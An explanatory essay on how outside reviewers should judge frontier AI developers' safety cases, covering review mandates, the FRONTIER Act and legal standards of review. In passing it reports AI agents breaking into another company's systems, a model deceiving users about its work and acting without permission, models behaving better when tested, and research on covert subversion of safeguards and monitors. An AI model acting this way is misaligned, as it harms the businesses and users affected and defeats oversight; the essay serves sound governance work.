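# How outside reviewers should assess AI developers' safety cases when no standard of adequacy is agreed

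## Safety cases, outside reviewers and the missing criterion of adequacy

A safety case is a document in which a company argues, step by step and from evidence, that its system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies write them for nuclear plants, railways and offshore petrochemical installations, where a regulator must approve the case before licensing anyone to build or operate. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have started to write them too. In regulated industries, the regulator typically sets the objective that a case has to meet. Frontier AI has no objective that developers, reviewers and governments all accept, so an outsider whom a developer asks to review its case must first work out what standard to apply.

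Buhl, Sett and colleagues at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, gave an early account of how safety cases might be applied to AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024). They emphasised that a safety case must contain an argument. The developer has to explain why the evidence is enough to conclude that the system poses no unacceptable risk, rather than only present test results or list the good practices it followed. This requirement grew out of criticism of an older approach in energy, petrochemicals and transport, where assurance meant following set design rules. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics complained that the rules did not push companies to think through the safety of their own systems.

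Safety cases have spread, but Buhl and colleagues found little empirical evidence on whether they do better. Practitioners mostly rate them as effective. Critics have long said that they create false assurance, because an adequate case is very hard to write and to review. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) use nearly the same definition as Buhl and colleagues, except that the system has to be "acceptably" safe. Much depends on what counts as acceptable, and they still call the debate about frontier AI cases nascent.

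A safety case has four parts: an objective, an argument, evidence and a scope. Buhl and colleagues illustrate them with a made-up model that anyone with a free account can use.

- The objective is that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths stays below 1 in 10 million.
- The argument is that the model could not cause serious harm even if it tried, because it crosses none of a list of capability red lines. Each red line becomes a smaller claim of its own.
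- The evidence includes reports of capability tests, a report from outside red-teamers (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses), the results of asking experts where the red lines belong, and a forecast of how much later improvements could add.
- The scope covers who has access, which safeguards run, and how much the model may improve before the developer has to write a new case.

The reviewer of such a structure needs to check whether the smaller claims together imply the objective, and whether the evidence supports each of them. Even if flawless tests showed that a model was well short of every red line, the case would still fail if the experts had drawn a red line in the wrong place or left one out. For the same reason, a developer that shows only that it followed its safety framework (its company-wide policy for managing risk) has not made a safety case. It must also explain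 why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

### Who writes the cases and who reviews them

Developers write their own safety cases. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* sets out the company's guidelines for doing so. It was published on 28 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI now holds that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and graders reward success. The documentation has to cover alignment training, containment and live monitoring, Bu Shuqing reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent,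 which the training team has to answer. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run. Auditors are to have enough access to check that the case holds.

Those guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* pointed out, and not what happens when staff or customers use the model. OpenAI addressed some of the rest in November. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. The company's Safety Advisory Group may review the determinations, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them.

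Anthropic's risk reports serve as safety cases wherever the company uses them to argue that a risk is acceptable. According to Anthropic's record of changes to its policy, since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees with a say in who sits on the company's board, has been able to request an external review of a risk report and has had to approve the reviewers. The version of the policy in force since July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has separate provisions on selecting reviewers, on their timing and access, and on what a review should contain. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) welcomed the added transparency but observed that the reports still rely largely on what the company says about itself. At Google DeepMind, internal councils review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold,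 according to the comparison *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* (2025).

Outside reviewers come from several trades. The best known are specialist evaluators, many of them non-profits. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four such groups, and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* gives the division of labour. METR examines alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce looks for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, helps to monitor and debug training. Apollo Research asks whether models could covertly work against their developer, and its remit is the closest of the four to a review of an argument. As Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports, Apollo will assess four claims:

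- that training did not give models an incentive to subvert safeguards;
- that strong tests and red-teaming do not bring subversion out;
- that models have not attempted it during internal use;
- that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it.

OpenAI describes all this work as "complementing our safety cases". As described, each group tests some of the claims a safety case would need, and the company itself judges whether the total risk is acceptable.

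Consultancies and auditors have become involved too. In September, Anthropic announced that evaluators from Accenture would work inside the company with access like an employee's, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The article also notes that Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Academics, such as Feakins and colleagues at the University of York, contribute methods. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, partly to build expertise that would otherwise be almost entirely within the companies. On 29 September, executives of six companies signed a White House document that includes a voluntary promise to work with an independent outside auditor or evaluator.

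A review can therefore inform three decisions: whether to continue training a model, whether to let staff use it, and whether to release it. The weight it carries in those decisions can vary. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, written for the AI Futures Project, Westover (2026) describes a popular proposal that would give third-party auditors a veto. If they found a company's safety case unconvincing, the company would have to halt development until it had met their concerns. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company's own leaders hold the veto.

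### Why nobody has settled how safe is safe enough

Buhl and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the field would have to agree on a "bar" that a safety case must clear, and they expected disagreement about it to grow as systems became more capable. They advised developers to start writing safety cases anyway, since the method would hardly improve without practice, but advised decision-makers not to rely on the results until the method was more robust. OpenAI, at least, has followed the first piece of advice. Its practice is harder to reconcile with the second, because in November 2026 it listed safety cases among the new processes that slow its releases and give it confidence to move forward.

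No standard is agreed partly because people disagree about how much risk to tolerate and what form a limit should take. The sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses a ceiling on probability, 1 in 10 million. Other industries often use bands: risk above an upper line is unacceptable, risk below a lower line needs no further work, and the operator must reduce risk in between as far as is reasonably practicable. Makers of self-driving cars commonly aim for their cars to be at least as safe as a human driver. AI developers have mostly used capability thresholds, which are only a proxy for risk. These are all respectable objectives, but the same model can be acceptable under one and unacceptable under another.

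A comparison with an earlier model is easier to apply than any of them. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 after the model did worse than its predecessor on alignment tests, deceiving users more often about what it had done and pushing ahead on tasks without permission. Recognizing that decline did not require an agreed limit on risk. But the comparison doesn't show whether the predecessor was safe enough, or how to judge a new model that is both more capable and better behaved.

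More data would not remove the disagreement about values, because two reviewers could agree on every estimate about a training run and still disagree about what risk is acceptable. In Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Sean Heelan objects that OpenAI treats its training as something that must go ahead with as few incidents as possible, when people expect a company to guarantee that it will not interfere with public infrastructure or other businesses at all. Mowshowitz would accept some expected damage if OpenAI could comfortably pay for it and did, but he considers unbounded damage potentially a very different situation.

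Even if they agreed on a limit, they would have to find out whether a model meets it, and test results are only loosely connected with harm in the world. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of human control over AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to generalise results beyond the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, added that the uncertainty grows when tests cover a whole system rather than a model, and grows further with many agents working together. Models also increasingly recognise tests, and may behave better in them than elsewhere. The tests still have value. Mallen thinks there is fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks for the sake of some very long-term goal. But that finding covers one kind of danger in one year's models, and a safety case needs a conclusion about everything in its scope.

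The methods of argument are also young, and the most developed one is becoming less useful. Buhl and colleagues distinguished several ways to argue that a model is safe: it is unable to do serious harm, controls would stop it, it can be trusted not to, or other AI systems have assessed it as safe. They judged that developers could already make reasonable arguments from inability, but that the other approaches lacked established methods. They also expected arguments from inability to stop working once models gained dangerous abilities. OpenAI's guidelines fit that expectation because they include alignment training, containment and monitoring, which support arguments that a model is trustworthy or under control. A developer would have little use for these measures if it only needed to show that its model was incapable of serious harm.

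OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings its own complexity. Westover holds that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, and that auditors will end up relying on "unprincipled judgements" which no industry standard could easily define. He is arguing for government limits on AI progress, which gives him a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of the alternative. OpenAI has the opposite incentive, so its admission is better evidence for the narrower point on which they agree, that no mature method exists. Mowshowitz praised OpenAI's list but doubted that doing everything on it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

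Reviewers have made more progress on the conditions they work under. Several evaluation groups have adopted a voluntary standard called AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions with questions about the circumstances of a test and about conflicts of interest. Under it, SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' abilities in biology, disclosed that it had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model, compared with the 20 or more that the standard describes as often necessary. The disclosure shows that the test was rushed, but deciding how good the results had to be for a release to be safe would require a different kind of standard. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to found a standards body by early 2027, under the working name Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which might address that question.

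### Three questions that reviewers tend to run together

Conrad Stosz, head of governance at Transluce, told NPR that it is hard to say at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient. He is right, and the word "sufficient" covers several problems. An invented example, referred to here as the specimen case, helps to separate them.

A developer wants to release a new model. Its staff set the model a dangerous task 300 times, and the model fails every time. The developer argues that the model cannot do the task, and that people who want to cause a catastrophe would therefore gain very little from it. It concludes that release would add less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe per year and calls this acceptable.

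The 300 trials are evidence of how often the model succeeds per attempt in the developer's own test, but the determination concerns a chance per year in the world. To get from one to the other, the developer needs further claims about how many people will try, how skilled they will be, and whether the model could help them along some route that the task does not represent. Even with those claims, no number of trials could establish that the chance is "acceptable".

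A criterion of adequacy defines how safe is safe enough, and the developer has set its own at a 1 in 10,000 chance of catastrophe a year. A reviewer who thinks that figure is far too high would object to the release even if every estimate in the case were right. A reviewer might well think so, since the ceiling in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues was a thousand times lower, though it applied to an event with at least 1,000 deaths, which may not be what this developer means by a catastrophe. Where the developer picks its own objective, Buhl and colleagues want the reviewer to assess that choice.

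The standard of review determines how wrong a developer must be before the reviewer rejects its determination. Suppose both sides agree that the maximum acceptable risk is 1 in 10,000, and the reviewer's own best estimate is 1 in 8,000. Under correctness review, the reviewer rejects the determination because the reviewer's answer differs from the developer's. Under reasonableness review, the reviewer asks whether a careful decision-maker could have reached the developer's conclusion on the evidence and reasons given, and with estimates this rough the answer may well be yes. The same evidence can therefore lead to a rejection or a pass, even though both sides agree on how much risk to tolerate.

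The burden of proof determines who loses if the matter stays unproved. A reviewer might be unable to reach a best estimate because the 300 trials fit a risk well above the limit about as well as one well below it. In that case, the model stays unreleased if the burden lies with the developer, but the release goes ahead if it lies with whoever objects. Safety cases traditionally place the burden on the developer. Buhl and colleagues, for example, assume that a system is unsafe until someone has argued convincingly that it is safe. OpenAI's rule that a model needs a safety review to advance to the next stage is consistent with this, at least on paper.

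A reviewer can be strict on one of these points and lenient on another, and ordinary phrases don't make clear which is which. "We found no evidence that the model is dangerous" sounds like a report on the model, but using it as a reason to release the model shifts the burden of proof to those who object. "The developer's conclusion was reasonable" may mean that the risk is acceptable, or only that the reviewer chose not to substitute their own judgement for the developer's. An agreed numerical limit on risk would not solve this problem. If the new standards body published a ceiling on yearly risk in 2027, a reviewer of the specimen case would still have to decide how large an error to tolerate and what to do when 300 trials are inconclusive.

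## Deciding what question the reviewer must answer

How much error a reviewer should tolerate depends on what the reviewer has to judge, and the laws, policies and contracts that call for outside review ask for quite different things. The question that such an instrument sets is the reviewer's mandate. In order of depth, there are four:

- Compliance review: did the developer follow its own safety framework?
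- Argument review: do the developer's evidence and reasoning support its determination?
- Adequacy review: are the framework and the safeguards good enough to control the risk?
- Independent investigation: how large is the risk, on evidence that the reviewer has gathered?

Each type of review examines something the previous one took for granted. A compliance reviewer accepts the framework as written. An argument reviewer checks whether the conclusion follows, but relies on the developer's evidence. An adequacy reviewer goes beyond the documents to examine the safeguards themselves, but usually works from the developer's list of dangers, whereas an investigator draws up a new list.

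The depth of a review is separate from its strictness, since a reviewer can investigate everything and still accept a large error, or check only the paperwork and accept no errors. Real engagements often mix the four questions, but agreeing in writing which ones the reviewer will answer is worth doing before the work starts, because people who hear only that a model "passed an external review" will tend to assume that the reviewer asked the deepest one.

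### Compliance review

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) distinguishes compliance from adequacy and argues for reviewing compliance. Neither the public nor most of a company's staff can see whether the company keeps the commitments in its framework. An outside review gives them some assurance. It probably also improves the company's conduct, because employees tend to perform better when they expect an audit.

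The reviewer can compare the company's conduct directly with the text of its framework. For a more thorough review, the reviewer first turns the text into either a list of controls that the company has or hasn't implemented, or a list of processes that should reach a certain level of maturity. The choice of evidence matters at least as much. Organisation charts and published policies show how a company intends to govern itself, and the lightest review that Homewood and colleagues describe uses only these. Internal reports, staff interviews, monitoring systems and code come closer to showing what the company does.

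Vague commitments are a serious obstacle to assessing compliance. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, described its risk thresholds as "speculative", and Anthropic's 2025 policy stated that the company "may also solicit external expert input" before final decisions. No conduct could breach a clause like that. Homewood and colleagues want companies to replace such clauses with if-then commitments, and they allow reviewers to report that they cannot determine compliance. Reviewers should use that option freely, because counting a commitment that cannot be breached as met raises the score without providing any information.

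Suppose the developer of the specimen case has a framework with two relevant rules. Staff must set the model the dangerous task at least 200 times before release, and a safety committee must approve the release. The logs show 300 attempts and the minutes record the approval, so the developer passes. Keeping these promises makes the company's other promises a little more credible. But the reviewer still doesn't know whether 200 attempts at this task was the right requirement.

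A failure can be just as narrow. If the committee had met the day after release, the developer would have broken its rule without making the model any more dangerous. Breaches vary greatly in importance. Even the most comprehensive approach that Homewood and colleagues suggest would delay a company's plans only for non-compliance in key areas.

Compliance work also needs different people than the other mandates do. Homewood and colleagues rated the Big Four accounting firms high on compliance experience and low on knowledge of frontier AI. They rated evaluation groups such as METR the other way round, and suggested pairing the two.

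### Argument review

In an argument review, the reviewer judges whether the developer was justified in reaching its conclusion. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier model developers, treats this as part of "confirmation", one of three functions it assigns to outside assessment. The assessor may re-run important tests or judge whether the tests measure what they are supposed to measure. In what the Forum calls a holistic review, which can include the analysis of a safety case, the assessor examines all the reasoning from the results to the decision.

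The specimen developer passed on compliance but fails here. According to the logs, the model refused the task in 260 of the 300 trials. Counting these refusals as failures followed the framework, which treated any trial without a success as a failure by the model. But the developer argued that the model cannot do the task, and a refusal is evidence only that the model would not do it when asked in that way. A user who asked differently might get a different result. That leaves 40 real attempts, which are much weaker evidence than the developer presented.

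Passing the review would have proved that the conclusion follows from the evidence in the file, if that evidence is what it appears to be. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documentation records how a developer intends its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. It also acknowledges that a reviewer without hands-on access will miss ways around the safeguards that a dedicated attacker would find, and that results vary with the reviewer's expertise.

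A developer can also pass an argument review by claiming less. If it had concluded only that the model did not complete the task in its test, the 300 trials would have fully supported that claim, but nobody would have learned whether to release the model. The mandate therefore has to name the claim under review, which should be the one the decision depends on. In the specimen case, that is the claim that release adds an acceptably small risk of catastrophe.

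### Adequacy review

Suppose the developer repairs its case. It repeats the trials on a version of the model trained not to refuse, finds that the model sometimes succeeds, and drops the claim that the model is incapable. The new argument relies on a filter that, according to the developer's documents, covers every route by which customers reach the model and stops almost every dangerous request. If the documents are right, the conclusion follows, and the case passes an argument review.

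An adequacy reviewer examines the running system and finds that the filter covers the company's own app but not the interface through which other businesses use the model. The safeguards are therefore inadequate, even though the case was well argued.

Findings like this one usually take hands-on work. The Frontier Model Forum uses "robustness" for assessments in which outsiders examine safety claims with methods different from the developer's. In adversarial testing, for example, they attack the safeguards as a malicious user would. The Forum reports that training a model to behave well often changes it only superficially, leaving harmful capabilities accessible. It also reports that safeguards that block direct requests may fail against indirect ones. An adequacy reviewer must also answer organisational questions: whether anyone reads a monitor's alerts, whether that person can shut off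 access, and whether the framework would require new tests after the next update.

A pass shows that the safeguards work well enough against the dangers that the reviewer considered. To give one, the reviewer needs a criterion for what the safeguards have to achieve, which shallower reviews don't require them to settle. A compliance reviewer can apply the framework's rules, and an argument reviewer can work with the developer's own limit and record any doubts about it. This makes compliance review the easiest mandate to agree on, but a company or legislature that offers nothing deeper leaves the main dispute, over how safe is safe enough, unresolved.

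### Independent investigation

An adequacy review can find that the safeguards are adequate for the risks the developer describes and still miss a danger the developer did not describe. Suppose the developer extends its filter to every route, and the filter now stops the requests it was designed to stop. Investigators then run their own tests with specialists they have chosen. They find that the model can guide a trained biologist through a long series of questions that each look harmless. The developer had worried about novices asking for instructions and had never considered this possibility. The investigators estimate the added risk at 1 in 2,000 a year, five times the developer's limit.

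The Frontier Model Forum calls assessments in which outsiders choose their own methods "open-ended". METR, for instance, has its own sets of tasks for measuring whether models can do AI research autonomously. If several groups reach the same conclusion by different methods, the conclusion becomes more credible. If a developer passes a single investigation, this shows only that the reviewer's estimate falls below the limit. The estimate may be wrong, and somebody still has to justify the limit.

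Investigations also depend on time, access and skill. An outside group may get little time; SecureBio had four business days with Astra. According to the Forum, few people combine skill in drawing out a model's abilities with deep knowledge of a dangerous field, and outside groups' methods vary in quality. The Forum insists that outside assessment cannot replace a developer's internal work. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, but it is fair to say that their staff know the systems better than any outsider. A rushed investigation may reveal less than a patient reading of the developer's own tests, even though the investigator has the deeper mandate.

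In supplementation, the Forum's remaining function, outside experts design tests for the developer or add capacity during busy periods. This isn't review in any of these senses, because nobody asks the experts whether the developer's claims are true. Goodfire's help debugging OpenAI's training looks like supplementation, whereas Apollo's assessment of four claims about subversion is closer to confirmation. When a company lists its outside partners, readers should check which of them were asked to judge a claim.

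### Two mandates in the FRONTIER Act

A bill before the US Congress, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would put both compliance and adequacy review into law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced it in July 2026 with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its heavier duties depend on a company's revenue and AI spending over the previous three years.

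| | Compliance audit | Adequacy assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Which developers | "Large": revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending | "Very large": revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending |
| Who reviews | A competent third party, without a licence | An independent verification organization (IVO) with a federal licence |
| How often | Every year | At least every six months |
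| Question | Has the developer substantially complied with its framework? | Do its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards keep catastrophic risk acceptable? |
| Independence | No financial interest in each other; pay cannot depend on the result | Independence from the AI industry, with disclosure of funding |
| Access | All information reasonably necessary; the developer may restrict note-taking and copying or require on-site review | Unredacted materials, staff and systems on request; security rules must be narrowly tailored |
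| Who gets the report | The developer, which sends redacted copies to officials | The developer and the Commerce Department at the same time |

The duties are cumulative, so a very large developer would undergo both reviews. For each, it would have to publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days.

The compliance audit is somewhat stronger than its name suggests. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company could not pass with an empty one. Each framework would have to explain how the developer sets its risk thresholds, decides on release and internal use, and employs a third party to test its safeguards. The auditor would also assess internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible for the framework have real authority. But the bill lists subjects a framework must address and mostly leaves the required level of safety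 to later regulations and the developer.

The IVO's mandate is broader. An IVO would have to assess models that a company uses only internally, describe every material limit on its own access, and report on whether the developer conforms to the developer's framework. The FRONTIER Act defines acceptable mitigation by weighing a model's benefits against its risks, so an IVO could hardly reach an opinion without some estimate of the risk. That need, and the threat of losing its licence if models it has verified fall short, push an adequacy assessment towards an independent investigation. But the mandate refers to the mitigation of "detected risks", and an IVO that read those words narrowly could leave the search for new dangers to the developer's own monitoring.

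The sponsors seem to have settled on this division late. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), their June discussion draft would have had licensed auditors visit large developers every six months to check compliance with the developers' safety plans. The bill, released seven weeks later, assigned the harder question of adequacy to licensed reviewers and compliance checks to auditors without a licence.

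Both mandates are also narrow. The bill counts only harms from a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage, and the incident must involve weapons, certain autonomous crimes or a model that evades control. A paper from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, notes that industry proposals for outside assessment mostly target catastrophic risk and may miss harms to civil rights, according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

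### What follows from a bad assessment

Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote that paper, says outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools". The FRONTIER Act supplies some of them. An IVO that found a weakness would recommend corrective action. The developer would have 14 days to describe what it had done or intended to do, and the IVO would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether that was enough. The developer would then send the government a report that included the opinion. If the IVO concluded that new information undermined an earlier favourable finding, it would have to issue a supplemental report within seven days.

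Section 5, which sets out these steps, does not expressly require the developer to carry out the corrections. Its fines of up to $1 million per violation per day apply to breaches of duties such as retaining an IVO, granting access and filing reports. Regulations could make corrective action mandatory in some circumstances, which the bill leaves the Under Secretary to define. As introduced, the bill would therefore let a developer continue after a bad assessment if it disclosed the assessment on time, unless the regulations or an emergency order stopped it.

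An IVO that judged a model to pose an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would last at most 45 days. A final order would need a written finding and would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new one. If the developer asked for a hearing, the burden of proof would fall on the Secretary, who would have to show that adequate evidence supported the order.

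Fathom (2026), a non-profit that developed and promotes the licensed-verifier model, welcomed the bill but wanted the government to have tools for closing gaps before a catastrophe is imminent. The wording may let the Secretary act earlier than that criticism implies. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material one. Read literally, the risk has to be present, but the catastrophe could be some way off. A developer would surely contest that reading, and an IVO would need the question settled in advance to know whether it had 72 hours to make a referral.

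### The bill's status in December 2026

None of this is law. In September the bill was with the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a November hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Then the Democrats won both chambers in the midterms. Trahan is now reworking the bill and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement.

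The largest change is that the bill, as introduced, would bar states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names the laws the clause targets: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that state laws more protective than the federal one would survive under an outline Trahan released on 19 November, but that she had not released the full text ten days later.

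The July text would largely replace state mandates on catastrophic risk with federal ones. Under the November outline, a reviewer might have to answer both a federal question and a stricter state question about the same model, and a pass on the federal question would not settle the state one. There is currently no comprehensive federal AI law, as Keith (2026) noted on 2 December in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

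### Government reviews and voluntary promises

A rival proposal would have the government investigate for itself. Under the American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, developers would give the National Security Agency access to certain models before release, along with information about training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to look for capabilities that could enable serious cyberattacks or help someone make chemical, biological or radiological weapons. Developers would generally have to follow its recommendations before releasing the model (MeriTalk, *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*).

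Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and the security clearances to do this work in the government's place. His bill would supply the independent evidence that a compliance audit lacks, but it covers only what a model can do, which is only part of the risk. The deadline also shifts the burden of proof onto the government, because the developer may release the model if the process is not completed in time. President Trump's executive order of 2 June takes a voluntary approach to the same task. It directs agencies to develop a framework under which developers can offer the government access for up to 30 days, and it expressly rules out mandatory licensing.

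Companies' own commitments also differ in how deep a review they call for. According to Homewood and colleagues, Anthropic and G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, had committed by 2025 to commissioning compliance reviews. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now request external reviews of the company's risk reports. A risk report may follow every rule about format and timing and still be poorly reasoned, so its reviewer has to judge the reasoning. The reviewer's access determines how much further the review can go.

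In Europe, the third draft of the code of practice for general-purpose AI recommended that companies assess whether they would adhere to their frameworks. As Homewood and colleagues describe it, each company would answer this compliance question about itself. The White House document that six companies' executives signed in September is less specific. Its promise to work with an independent "auditor or evaluator" could lead to different kinds of review. An accounting firm might check that a company follows its own procedures, while an evaluation group might attack the model for a week, and the public would learn different things from each.

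A reviewer given such a loose mandate should narrow it before accepting the work. The letter of engagement can name the determination under review, the version of the framework that applies, the evidence the reviewer will take on trust, and the person who must respond if the answer is no. If the specimen developer asked only for "an external review", the reviewer should insist on reviewing at least the argument for release. A compliance review would have passed the model on the basis of 300 trials, even though the model never attempted the task in 260 of them.

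## Reasonableness and correctness as standards of review

Once the reviewer and the developer have agreed on the question, they still have to settle how wrong the developer's answer must be before the reviewer rejects it. Courts have worked on this problem for decades, because judges often review decisions by officials who know far more than they do about immigration, car safety or nuclear waste. Auditors face a similar problem whenever a company's accounts contain a figure that nobody can look up, such as the eventual cost of a lawsuit. Both professions have had to spell out what a reviewer may and may not do, though an AI developer may deserve less deference than a public agency does.

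### Reasonableness review after *Vavilov*

The Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada v. Vavilov* (2019) gives an unusually full account of the two standards. Alexander Vavilov was born in Toronto in 1994 to Russian spies living under false names. Canadian law makes almost everyone born in the country a citizen, except the children of diplomats and of any other "representative or employee in Canada of a foreign government". In 2014 the Registrar of Citizenship decided that this phrase covered spies and cancelled Vavilov's citizenship certificate. The judges had to decide how closely to examine her reading of the law.

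The judges held that courts should presume that the standard of review is reasonableness. Canadian courts had previously chosen a standard case by case, partly by comparing the official's expertise with their own, and the judges found that this had become unwieldy. They based the new presumption on respect for the legislature's choice to give a decision to an official rather than a court. Expertise still counts, but only later, when a judge considers whether the decision was reasonable. No legislature has given AI developers the choice of how much risk the public should bear, so anyone who borrows the presumption for safety cases needs a different justification for it.

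Under reasonableness review, the judge begins with the reasons that the official gave. The judge does not ask what they would have decided in the official's place, map out the range of acceptable answers, or look for the correct one. "We do not make our own yardstick", as a lower court had put it in a passage that the Supreme Court of Canada adopted. Two kinds of flaw make a decision unreasonable:

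- The reasoning fails on its own terms. The conclusion does not follow from the analysis, nobody can trace how the official got past a critical point, or the argument depends on a fallacy such as circular reasoning or an unfounded generalisation.
- The decision is untenable given the facts and the law. The official misunderstood or ignored important evidence, for example, or did not engage with a central objection, or departed from a long-standing practice without explaining why.

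The flaw has to be serious. The judges warned against a "line-by-line treasure hunt for error", and an omission matters only if it makes the court lose confidence in the result. A court also may not reweigh the evidence. If two studies conflict and the official had a sensible reason for preferring one, the judge accepts that choice, even if the judge would have chosen the other.

In other respects the standard is stricter than the word "reasonable" suggests. A judge who finds a hole in the reasons may not fill it with better reasons, so a defensible outcome falls if the official reached it by a bad route. Officials also cannot rescue thin reasons by pointing to internal records that the affected person never saw. A developer would breach the equivalent rule if it published a one-page justification for a release and told critics that the real analysis was confidential. (A reviewer with access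 to the confidential analysis is in a different position, since the developer has given its reasons to the reviewer.)

Vavilov won. Seven of the nine judges found it unreasonable to apply the exception to children whose parents had no diplomatic privileges or immunities. They also accepted that a provision may have only one reasonable reading. In such cases, the choice of standard makes little difference.

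In these court cases, the challenger bears the burden of proof, as Administrative Law Matters' *The Meaning of Reasonableness Review after Vavilov* notes, whereas in safety cases the developer bears it. A reviewer who adopts the courts' standard could easily adopt their burden of proof too without noticing. The developer would then win unless someone else proved a serious flaw, which is far more lenient than review in either field is meant to be. A reviewer can avoid this by using the courts' list of flaws while requiring the developer to show that its case is free of them.

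Canadian lawyers still disagree about how much deference the standard allows in practice. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's plain-language summary, the other two judges in the case complained that the majority had left courts too much room to replace experts' decisions with their own. Aird & Berlis' *Reasonableness Prevails, But It's Starting To Look Like Correctness* (2023) described the line between the standards as blurring. Mondaq's *Don't just do it—justify it* cited a later ruling, *Pepa v. Canada*, as further proof that the standard is "not a free pass" for officials. Some of the variation probably comes from the judges themselves. According to an account in *Reasonableness Review After Vavilov*, some are hostile to official discretion and try to minimize it, while others are comfortable deferring, especially to people who can plausibly claim expertise. Two reviewers of a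 safety case could differ in the same way, so the letter of engagement should both name the standard and list the flaws that would lead to rejection.

### Questions that courts keep for themselves

A court that applies correctness review decides the question itself, and may uphold the official's answer or replace it. The judge should still read the official's reasoning and may adopt it if it is persuasive.

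Canadian courts use correctness review where a legislature has told them to. A right of appeal to a court counts as such an instruction for questions of law, but on appeals about facts the court corrects only a "palpable and overriding error". Courts also use correctness review for three types of legal question whatever the legislature has said: constitutional questions, general questions of central importance to the whole legal system, and questions about where one administrative body's powers end and another's begin. These questions need a single, final answer. For instance, every tribunal must apply the same rules on the confidentiality of a client's dealings with a lawyer.

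High stakes alone do not put a question in these categories. The Supreme Court of Canada stressed that a dispute may be of wide public concern and still get only reasonableness review. A reviewer therefore cannot use this case to argue that catastrophe is too serious for deference, although there may be other good arguments for that view. The case better supports correctness review of questions on which all developers need the same answer. If a common limit applied to the yearly risk of catastrophe, for example, one company should not be able to meet it by counting only events with a million deaths while its competitor counts events with a thousand. A reviewer could decide independently what counts as a catastrophe and still defer to the developer's estimate of the risk.

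### The American test for arbitrary decisions

US courts set aside agency decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Justice White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*, explained what this means in a dispute about car safety. A 1977 rule required carmakers to fit new cars with devices, such as airbags or automatic seatbelts, that protect people without any action on their part. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year. In 1981 the agency scrapped the rule before it took effect.

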